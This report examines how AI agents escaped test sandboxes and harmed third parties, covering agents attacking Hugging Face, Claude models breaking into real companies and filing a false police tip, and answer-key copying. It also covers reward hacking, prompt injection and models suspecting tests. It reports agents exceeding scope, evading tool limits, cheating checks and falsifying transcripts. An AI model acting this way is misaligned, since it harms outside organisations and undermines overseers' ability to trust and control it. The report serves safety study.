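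GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. It reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, although the test treated the two agents as separate. It also tried to get around account and request limits, registered accounts with outside network services, and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for software in the range, but the set-up did not work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

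UK AISI's instructions were more specific than Anthropic's. The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not specify how they could use the internet or prohibit deceiving people. The case weakens Anthropic's suggestion that a clear scope would probably have been enough, although a scope that covered internet use might have worked better. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so UK AISI does not think this mistake fully explains the misbehavior.

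The institute had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. Willison was surprised that these tests had none, and he thought the result entirely predictable given that the classifiers were also off. An allowlist would have blocked some of the routes the agents used, such as the file-transfer service. It might not have stopped the main attack, because it would probably have included GitHub as a source of tools, and the agent could attack the project through the same site. To prevent that, a filter would have to let agents download from GitHub but stop them from creating accounts or posting.

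### An answer key on an allowed site

Even read-only internet access can spoil a test. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, used UK AISI's benchmark software to evaluate Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Frontier Security's sandbox blocked most of the web but allowed GitHub so that the software could fetch and update packages. GitHub also hosted the benchmark, so Kimi K3 downloaded the benchmark's files and read the answers in them instead of solving the task.

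ComplexDiscovery classifies this as a failure of network rules and of the benchmark's integrity, not as an escape. Kimi K3 did not break into any systems, and the main damage was to the test result. Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, said the model lacked guardrails that would have stopped it. A cyber classifier might not have helped, though, because downloading a public repository does not look like hacking. Keeping the answers off any site the sandbox could reach would have been more dependable.

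### The cases compared

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned clients that treating such incidents as one kind of failure could lead them to choose the wrong remedy, ComplexDiscovery reports. The table includes the Hugging Face intrusion for comparison.

| Case | Kind of failure | Stated scope | Third party affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, ExploitGym | Escape through a package service | Only the specified flaw in each target program | Hugging Face and several outside account holders | Agents ran code on production servers and copied private code |
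| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Misconfiguration; broken stop command | No limits given; prompt said offline | Owner of an unrelated machine | Administrator access; one person's information read |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Misconfiguration; matching company name | No limits given; prompt said offline | Company with a similar name | User data copied; an account deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5, Irregular exercise | Misconfiguration | No limits given; prompt said offline | Operators of 15 systems, apparently all security companies | Malicious package ran; one company's database entered |
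| Anthropic research model | Misconfiguration; target shut down | No limits given; prompt said offline | One unrelated company | Files downloaded; model stopped on recognising the company |
| OpenAI model, Irregular exercise | Misconfiguration; matching company name | Simulated environment; prompt said offline | Owner of a real website | Website exploited and its credentials used |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Misconfiguration | Not published | One unnamed company | Weakness exploited; reported changes to its systems unconfirmed |
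| Google's Gemini, three cases | Misconfiguration; matching company name | A fictional company's software | Three companies | Protected systems entered; reportedly no data taken |
| Claude Mythos 5, UK AISI | Deliberate access, used beyond scope | Listed networks; no rules on internet use | Open-source maintainers and other GitHub users | Maintainer refused the malicious code; no harm found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI | Deliberate access, used beyond scope | Listed networks; no rules on internet use | Providers of outside online services | Accounts misused; exposed server did not work |
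| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Allowlist too broad for the test | Not published | None known | Answers copied; test result invalid |

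## What happens when agents in ordinary use act on other people's systems?

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that the misbehaviour in its four break-ins was unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, the company disclosed milder misbehaviour in tasks unrelated to hacking.

### Obstacles in everyday tasks

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers automated evaluations and work by the company's staff. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed tokens or fees that restricted access to data. It also used URL-shortening services to evade the limits of its page-fetching tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic briefed the White House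 and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations.

The tasks in the detailed cases were web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts several of these cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for an analysis but could not reach it. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server.

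In another case, Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. In a third case, during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee.

Web pages often carry tokens so that a visitor's browser can load the data on display. An agent that picks one up is using it for something the agency did not offer, though it has not defeated a security control. In the university case, the agent went further and broke into someone else's server, running commands through a software flaw without being asked to. Anthropic's September judgement therefore holds only for the severity of the behaviour. The company considers the October cases significantly less severe than the earlier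 ones and says they had minimal real-world impact. Most of the organisations are unnamed, so outsiders have little means of checking this.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping as it should. Similar obstacles preceded the break-ins in Irregular's exercises. A dead target is unusual in a hacking exercise, but office workers encounter unavailable tools and paywalls every day.

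*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) compares Anthropic's disclosure with incidents in which OpenAI agents worked together to break into websites in search of information, including some sites run by the Australian government.

### A false tip about a murder

The best-documented case, which did not involve persistence, occurred in an automated test. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on the market, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model came to a page about an unsolved homicide on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site with a form for tips. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a perpetrator. The model left the contact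 fields empty and submitted the form.

Claude's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but the police would have received the same false statement whatever the model's intent.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October by their account,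 or 8 October by its own.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then finished its search for further break-ins, which also covered many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A single false form among millions of routine page visits is much harder to find than an intrusion. In this case, the receiving organisation's spam filter did more to limit the harm than any of Anthropic's controls.

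A network filter could have stopped the tip only by distinguishing reading from writing. Browsers usually use different types of request to submit a form and to load a page, so a filter can block form submissions and still allow page views. But many search boxes and catalogues also work through forms, so a strict rule would make parts of the web unusable. It would also miss some attacks, because a request that appears only to read a page can still exploit a flaw in the server.

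Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It has also moved some public evaluations offline, stopped running others, and begun moving its internal agents onto centrally managed infrastructure.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier measure, a classifier that blocks an action when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. It would probably not have blocked the tip in the police case, because the model's internet access was expected.

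Customers cannot use the same remedy, because an agent that searches the web has to be online. According to Сизов, Anthropic says that alignment training is not yet sufficient for search and computer use, two of the main things people want agents for. The company believes that more precise evaluation instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but according to the Korean summary, real users give vague tasks every day.

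### The user's loss and the stranger's

An agent that deletes its user's files harms the person who chose to run it. That person can keep backups, restrict the agent's access or stop using it. The police department had none of these options. It had not agreed to take part in a test, saw no request for permission and could not switch the agent off.

Companies have less incentive to prevent harm to other people's systems than to their own. A company that loses its own database has an immediate reason to tighten its agent's settings. If the agent instead takes data from a public dashboard without paying, the company gets what it wanted and may never hear of a problem. Permission prompts also protect the user's systems better than other people's, because they leave the decision to the user, who can judge a risk to their own files but often has no authority over the other system and no information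 about it.

Some accidents affect both the organization using an agent and third parties. If an agent leaks a clinic's records, the clinic loses control of its data, but the patients bear much of the harm. In the staff session at OpenAI where a model tried to enter colleagues' machines, the colleagues worked for the same company but were not involved in the task. Counts of agent incidents often do not separate these groups, so a large total may provide little evidence about third parties.

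### Instructions from strangers

Nobody was trying to mislead Claude in the October cases, but an agent can also do harm because an outsider has redirected it. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker can be another AI agent. During UK AISI's tests, the Mythos 5 agent that attacked an open-source project also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools.

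Suppose a shopkeeper's agent answers the shop's email. It runs in a virtual machine with no flaws, and the network rules allow it to contact only the mail service. An email arrives that tells the agent to send every customer new bank details for their payments. The agent follows this instruction. The mail service accepts the messages because the shop's login is valid, and customers believe them because they come from the shop. The customers' money goes to a thief even though the sandbox worked perfectly, with no code leaving the virtual machine and no connection going to a forbidden address.

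Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The attacker lacks the authority to do something, so they get the program to use its own authority to do it for them. A sandbox limits what the agent's code can reach, but the harm here comes from an action the agent is allowed to take.

A proxy like Docker's hides the shop's password from the agent, so an injected instruction cannot make the agent reveal it. But the proxy still adds the password to whatever the agent sends, including the fraudulent emails. Anthropic's proxy for GitHub also checks where an upload is going. That check works because the permission is easy to express as a rule, but no comparably simple rule separates an honest email to a customer from a dishonest one.

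The shopkeeper could let the agent draft messages but not send them, or let it reply only to the person who wrote. Another design uses one agent to read strangers' emails and a second to send replies, with only a few fixed kinds of information passing between them. These measures limit what an injected instruction can do even if the model follows it, but they also remove some of the convenience that led the shopkeeper to use an agent. Filters that look for injected instructions keep that convenience, but their usefulness depends on how often they miss one.

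The same limits would help when there is no attacker. An agent without permission to submit forms could not have sent the police tip, whether the idea came from its own example task or from a sentence hidden on the page.

### What the settings leave reachable

After the research stage, OpenAI puts less emphasis on sandboxes. It lists alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale" for released products. The shift is understandable, since a released agent has to reach its user's accounts and other people's websites to be useful, but it leaves more to settings the user controls.

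Anthropic's *Tools reference*, part of the Claude Code manual, lists the agent's built-in tools and explains how users can control which ones Claude may use and when it must ask first. Users can write permission rules in the settings, add hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work), or give a subagent (a helper that handles part of the task) its own list of tools. They can also connect outside services through MCP, a common standard for giving models new tools. Each connection extends what the agent can affect, possibly well beyond the machine it runs on.

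These controls let a careful user restrict what an agent can do, but they give no say to the people affected by its actions. Once a user has permanently allowed a site, Claude Code's sandbox does not protect that site from what the agent sends. Claude Cowork's folder limits do not protect someone who receives a harmful message. The problem is worse when an agent works in its user's own browser, because every site where the user is logged in will accept the agent's actions as the user's.

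Anthropic also maintains a list of sites that Claude Code's fetching tool may not visit. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes an informal test of this over two days in September. Before fetching a page, Claude Code sends only the site's name to Anthropic for checking. The tool refused to visit Reddit, the BBC, The Economist and The Verge, and sent them no requests. Anthropic has not published its criteria, and a check based only on a site's name cannot distinguish a harmless page from a sensitive one on the same site.

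Website owners can refuse Claude, but many of their methods depend on the agent identifying itself. In Saxton's test, CNN's server rejected a request from Claude but returned the normal page to an ordinary request, which an agent with a command line can often send too. Some sites use stronger checks that challenge anything other than a real browser, and Booking.com blocked a direct request this way. The weaker methods work only if the agent accepts the refusal, and Claude has sometimes looked for a way around a limit on its tools, as in the October cases with URL shorteners.

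### How little the public record contains

The most careful public collection of such incidents is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which has 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their user's intention. METR began it for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR scores each case on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence (METR, 2026).

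Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is moderately reassuring about the incidents in the collection, but not about any that companies missed or kept to themselves, and METR says much more severe ones may exist.

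The incidents come from a narrow range of sources. Eighteen are from METR's own capability tests, where its staff quickly reviewed more than 100 cheating solutions and picked the most interesting. Companies contributed two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. Of those 24, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three are from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share is better evidence that it publishes a lot than that its models behave badly.

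METR's criterion also fits third-party harm poorly, because it covers only agents that acted against their user's intention. An agent that did exactly what its user wanted at a stranger's expense would not qualify. The police tip might be a borderline case, since the instructions had not forbidden form submissions. The severity scores reflect how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent, not the damage to outsiders. A model, Claude Opus 4.7, assigned the scores within each level, although seven of the incidents come from its own system card.

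Larger incident counts are weaker evidence. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a review of more than 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 that found 698 incidents related to scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its user did not set. Credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing publicity alone may not account for the increase. But the transcripts were public and often lacked context, and some users deliberately provoke strange behaviour. People are also more likely to post an alarming conversation than a dull one. Dividing 698 by 180,000 therefore does not give a failure rate for agents in use.

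Incident databases have a different problem, because they can mix simulated behaviour with real-world harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), describes blackmail and cheating by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in simulations and notes that no real-world harm occurred. Such findings may belong in a database of hazards, but counting every entry as an injury would overstate the number of injuries.

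Developers could produce much better figures because they hold the transcripts. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses and making unauthorised data transfers in less than 0.0002%. These figures exclude anything the monitor missed. The first could still mean almost 100 circumventions per million responses, and it does not show how many affected an outsider.

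The best-documented cases of harm to third parties come from laboratories' own tests and staff use, not from customers' sessions. Harm from customers' sessions is hard for outsiders to document, because a website owner may see only an odd form or an unusual burst of requests, with nothing to connect it to an AI agent. The police in Philadelphia did not recognise their case until Anthropic contacted them.

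METR wants AI companies to log agent incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

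## Why did the models go on, and how willing are current ones to cross a boundary?

If a model stopped whenever it noticed that it had left its test, third parties would have some protection even after a sandbox failed. In the summer's incidents, a few models stopped, but others attacked real systems for hours. Whether a model's judgment can count as a layer of containment depends on why those models continued and how often newer ones would do the same.

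### How Anthropic investigated its models

Anthropic's September assessment examined three of its four break-ins in depth. Anthropic's researchers read each model's chain of thought alongside its actions. They cut transcripts off at chosen points, inserted a question from a human (such as whether the target was real) and recorded the answers. In resampling, they restarted a model many times from the same point, often after editing what it had seen, and counted how often it repeated the harmful action. If a model repeats the action just as often after seeing proof that a website is real, a mistaken belief about the website probably did not cause the action.

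The researchers also used interpretability tools to try to read a model's internal activity. One turns this activity into paragraphs of English, and another measures how closely it resembles the activity that normally comes before a given word.

All these methods have weaknesses. A chain of thought can leave things out, answers vary with the wording of the question, and the tool that writes English sometimes produces false statements. A resampled transcript still contains the model's earlier bad behaviour, which may encourage more of it. Other models did most of the scoring, and a grader that is too strict will be too strict on both edited and unedited transcripts. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between the two than in any single percentage.

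In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude seemed to have attacked real companies because it thought they were simulated, as it repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought. On 31 August, Anthropic added two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment calls these biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. If the models had simply been mistaken, clearer evidence would have stopped them, but in the experiments it often did not.

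### Mythos 5 and the evidence it explained away

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each command output, without context, from the run in which the model published a malicious package. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly read new evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the real internet but rarely did so during the task.

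The timing also suggests bias. When researchers interrupted the transcript shortly after the model had settled on its plan, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

In another experiment, the researchers added signs of a real network just before the model committed to the plan. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before. In one run it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet kept it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

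Reminders wore off quickly. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the last thing it had read was a message limiting it to the systems named in its task, but in 40% when that message came three turns earlier. The researchers inserted these messages into a run that was already going wrong, so the result does not show how well a clear rule at the start would have worked. But such a rule would have had to keep working for far longer than three turns, because the original run lasted almost 1,900 actions.

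It is less clear whether Mythos 5 was being dishonest. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. In 44 of the 234 actions where it called the environment simulated in its reasoning, an interpretability tool produced a description of a real environment. Anthropic considers this weak evidence. The answer may not matter much for containment, because what the model said about its surroundings had little influence on what it did.

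### Opus 4.7 and the research model

When asked whether the company it was attacking really existed, Claude Opus 4.7 said yes 89% of the time and never said no. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the company's system, but when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. In replays of key moments, its reasoning touched on permission unprompted in only 1.5% of runs.

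Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which still interacted with the site in about two-thirds of runs. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read from the site. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 respected prohibitions but treated their absence as permission, which gives little protection to a company whose website has no such notice.

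The internal research model took more care. After its target disappeared, it spent roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of a real network, compared with 31% in the original run. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

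This model eventually recognised a real company and stopped, which had looked like good judgment. But when Anthropic restarted it from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company name with a made-up one, so evidence that the company was real did matter, but not enough to make stopping likely.

Anthropic points out that a small chance of stopping can add up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But the same mistaken belief may well persist from one action to the next, in which case the model could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

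The research model was more willing to give up than these figures suggest. When Anthropic edited the model's instructions to offer a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also repeatedly tried to quit, using a command that did not work. At least for models like these, a working quit command might therefore prevent more harm than another warning.

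It would not have been enough for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They knew the attack was outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the others.

### Impossible tasks, long runs and other agents

Many of those agents had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

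Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate, that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the permitted flaw. Both figures can be right only if models got correct answers on some of those programs without using that flaw.

OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products offer. An agent with an impossible task will tend to use more of its budget, so it is hard to separate the effects of difficulty and reasoning time. Either way, a short test on solvable tasks would have missed much of this behaviour.

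The presence of other agents probably made things worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

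Vaid studied cheating on automated checks, not attacks on third parties, but the experiments make the rapid recruitment on OpenAI's message board less surprising. They also suggest that a model may look better behaved when tested alone than when tested in a group.

### What training rewarded

Agents looked for another way because their tasks were impossible, but that does not explain why they were willing to use someone else's systems. Both companies think training is part of the reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including cheating if the grader rewards it.

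OpenAI gives examples from the training of the models in the Hugging Face attack. One agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. It found a flaw that let it into the environment holding the original, copied the answer and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time.

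OpenAI reviewed one training run behind the research model and found that this kind of probing increased as training went on. The company tries to repair such tasks but runs too many to catch every fault. It also often wants agents to find clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to say exactly what training should punish.

Anthropic had similar trouble months before its incidents became known. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and padding its answers with caveats to earn a reward for honesty. By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. Its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some earlier warnings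 as false alarms.

To see what such faults could do, Anthropic researchers trained a model they call Hacker-Opus on 80 real environments that they knew to be vulnerable to cheating (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). They then tested it in simulations based on the summer's incidents. It broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked third parties in search of an answer key, in one case after describing its target as real. In another simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and decided against it on ethical grounds, but Hacker-Opus carried out the attack anyway. Without this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack.

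This comparison is the best evidence that reward hacking can produce such behaviour, because the two versions differed only in the extra training. It does not prove that reward hacking caused the real incidents, because Hacker-Opus was trained on an unusually high concentration of bad environments and everything it attacked was simulated by another model. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor, which seems about right.

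Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Anthropic's classifiers flagged milder forms of it in 3.4% of training episodes early on and about 2% late in training, so training does not seem to have steadily encouraged them. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the setting was simulated. When one task required buying a ticket, the model paid with a colleague's card and justified this by saying it was in a sandbox. That was true, but the habit is dangerous in a model that cannot reliably tell when it is outside a sandbox.

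Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably contributed. The company trained two versions, only one of which had practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version without this training because staff found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. The September assessment calls leaving out these tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained an intermediate version of the model on a wider range of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

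### How often newer models cross the line

Anthropic built simulated versions of the summer's incidents and tested its models in them. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An action counted as severe if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. The sandbox scenario used ordinary programming work that a model could not finish without crossing a boundary. The last scenario was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

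| Model | Severe action in capture-the-flag | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
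| Opus variant trained to cheat | – | – | 38% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but in the capture-the-flag scenario they did worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which had both broken into real systems. Progress is clearer in the sandbox scenario, which also shows that models try to cross boundaries in ordinary programming, not just in hacking exercises.

These results do not measure how often the models would misbehave in real use, because an automated auditor actively tried to provoke them and Anthropic does not know how often comparable situations arise outside its tests. A result in one scenario also does not predict the result in another. Mythos 5 took severe actions in most of the capture-the-flag runs but never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, although the researchers had made that attack technically easy.

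Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, the new model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement over Mythos 5, but a laboratory that ran 10,000 comparable tasks with the same weakness would still expect about 310 crossings.

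Outside tests allow some comparison between companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

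*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This is close to third-party harm, but other kinds of cheating would affect only the user, so the overall cheating rate does not show how often a model would damage a stranger's system.

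With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the difference between 1% and 60% is too large to dismiss for that reason. An operator could reasonably consider it when choosing a model. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the main argument for doing so. The Hacker-Opus experiment supports that argument, since a model that learned to cheat on training tasks went on to attack simulated third parties.

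Other tests give less flattering results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, which is another reason to be careful about using follow-up questions as evidence. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, quotes a METR finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. The same model took severe actions in only 21% of Anthropic's capture-the-flag runs. The tests measure different behaviour, but the contrast shows that a single rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves in general.

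Even counting the cheats is difficult, because human inspectors and model judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on either by planting known shortcuts in programming tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This gives a more reliable count of those cheats, but it misses any that nobody planted.

### When a model suspects a test

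A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. If it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test will overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model behaves better than usual, which it may do when it thinks someone is judging its conduct.

Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario shows signs of the first effect. In every run with a severe action, Mythos 5 had said that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of these runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The people were in fact simulated, and Mythos 5 may have been able to tell from their messages, which a model had written.

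The models' belief that they were in a simulation does not show that they would have behaved well in the real world, because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic suspects that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. Such a model can hold this belief anywhere, so the belief does not protect third parties.

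The opposite effect is harder to detect. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks a grader or monitor will reward. Such a model could behave well in a test and differently when it expected a different reward. Hacker-Opus, a partial example, appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or gave it nothing to gain by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary evaluations that anything was wrong.

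This makes the good results for Mythos 5.2 difficult to interpret. Help Net Security reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have believed it was being tested, and the 3.1% figure came from a different test. But if the model considers the possibility in nearly every run, there are very few other runs to compare against.

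Records of real incidents avoid part of this problem, because the systems in them were real. Anthropic took the moments just before its models' three main break-ins, replayed them with newer models, and checked whether those models took the next harmful step. Mythos 5.1 declined in roughly 75–85% of the samples at each point. Opus 5 declined every time at the point where Mythos 5 had chosen to publish its package, about half the time where Opus 4.7 had found the real company, and almost never where the research model had begun attacking its target's neighbours. These figures are rough, because each replay covered only one turn and began with another model's history. But Opus 5's results vary so much that anyone relying on its judgment would need to know in advance which kind of situation it would face.

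## Which threats must containment be designed for?

A model's judgment varies so much between situations that the designers of a sandbox have to decide what behaviour the sandbox must withstand. Security engineers record these decisions in a threat model, which states who or what could cause harm, what that actor knows and can do, what it is trying to achieve, and who would be hurt. Without a threat model, nobody can judge whether a sandbox is adequate. A container may be enough for a faulty program that deletes the wrong files, but not for an agent that searches the kernel for a vulnerability it can use to escape.

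*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) lists six things to record for each threat: the actor, the path it takes, the boundary it crosses, the part of the system it targets, the resulting harm, and the control meant to prevent it. The entry for the control should include any remaining risk and evidence that the control was active during the run.

Singh and colleagues also distinguish harm outside a sandbox from corruption of the evidence produced inside it. Even if every action stayed inside the sandbox, an agent could mislead the operators by altering the records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused harm outside and falsified some transcripts, so a design that dealt only with the network would have missed part of the problem.

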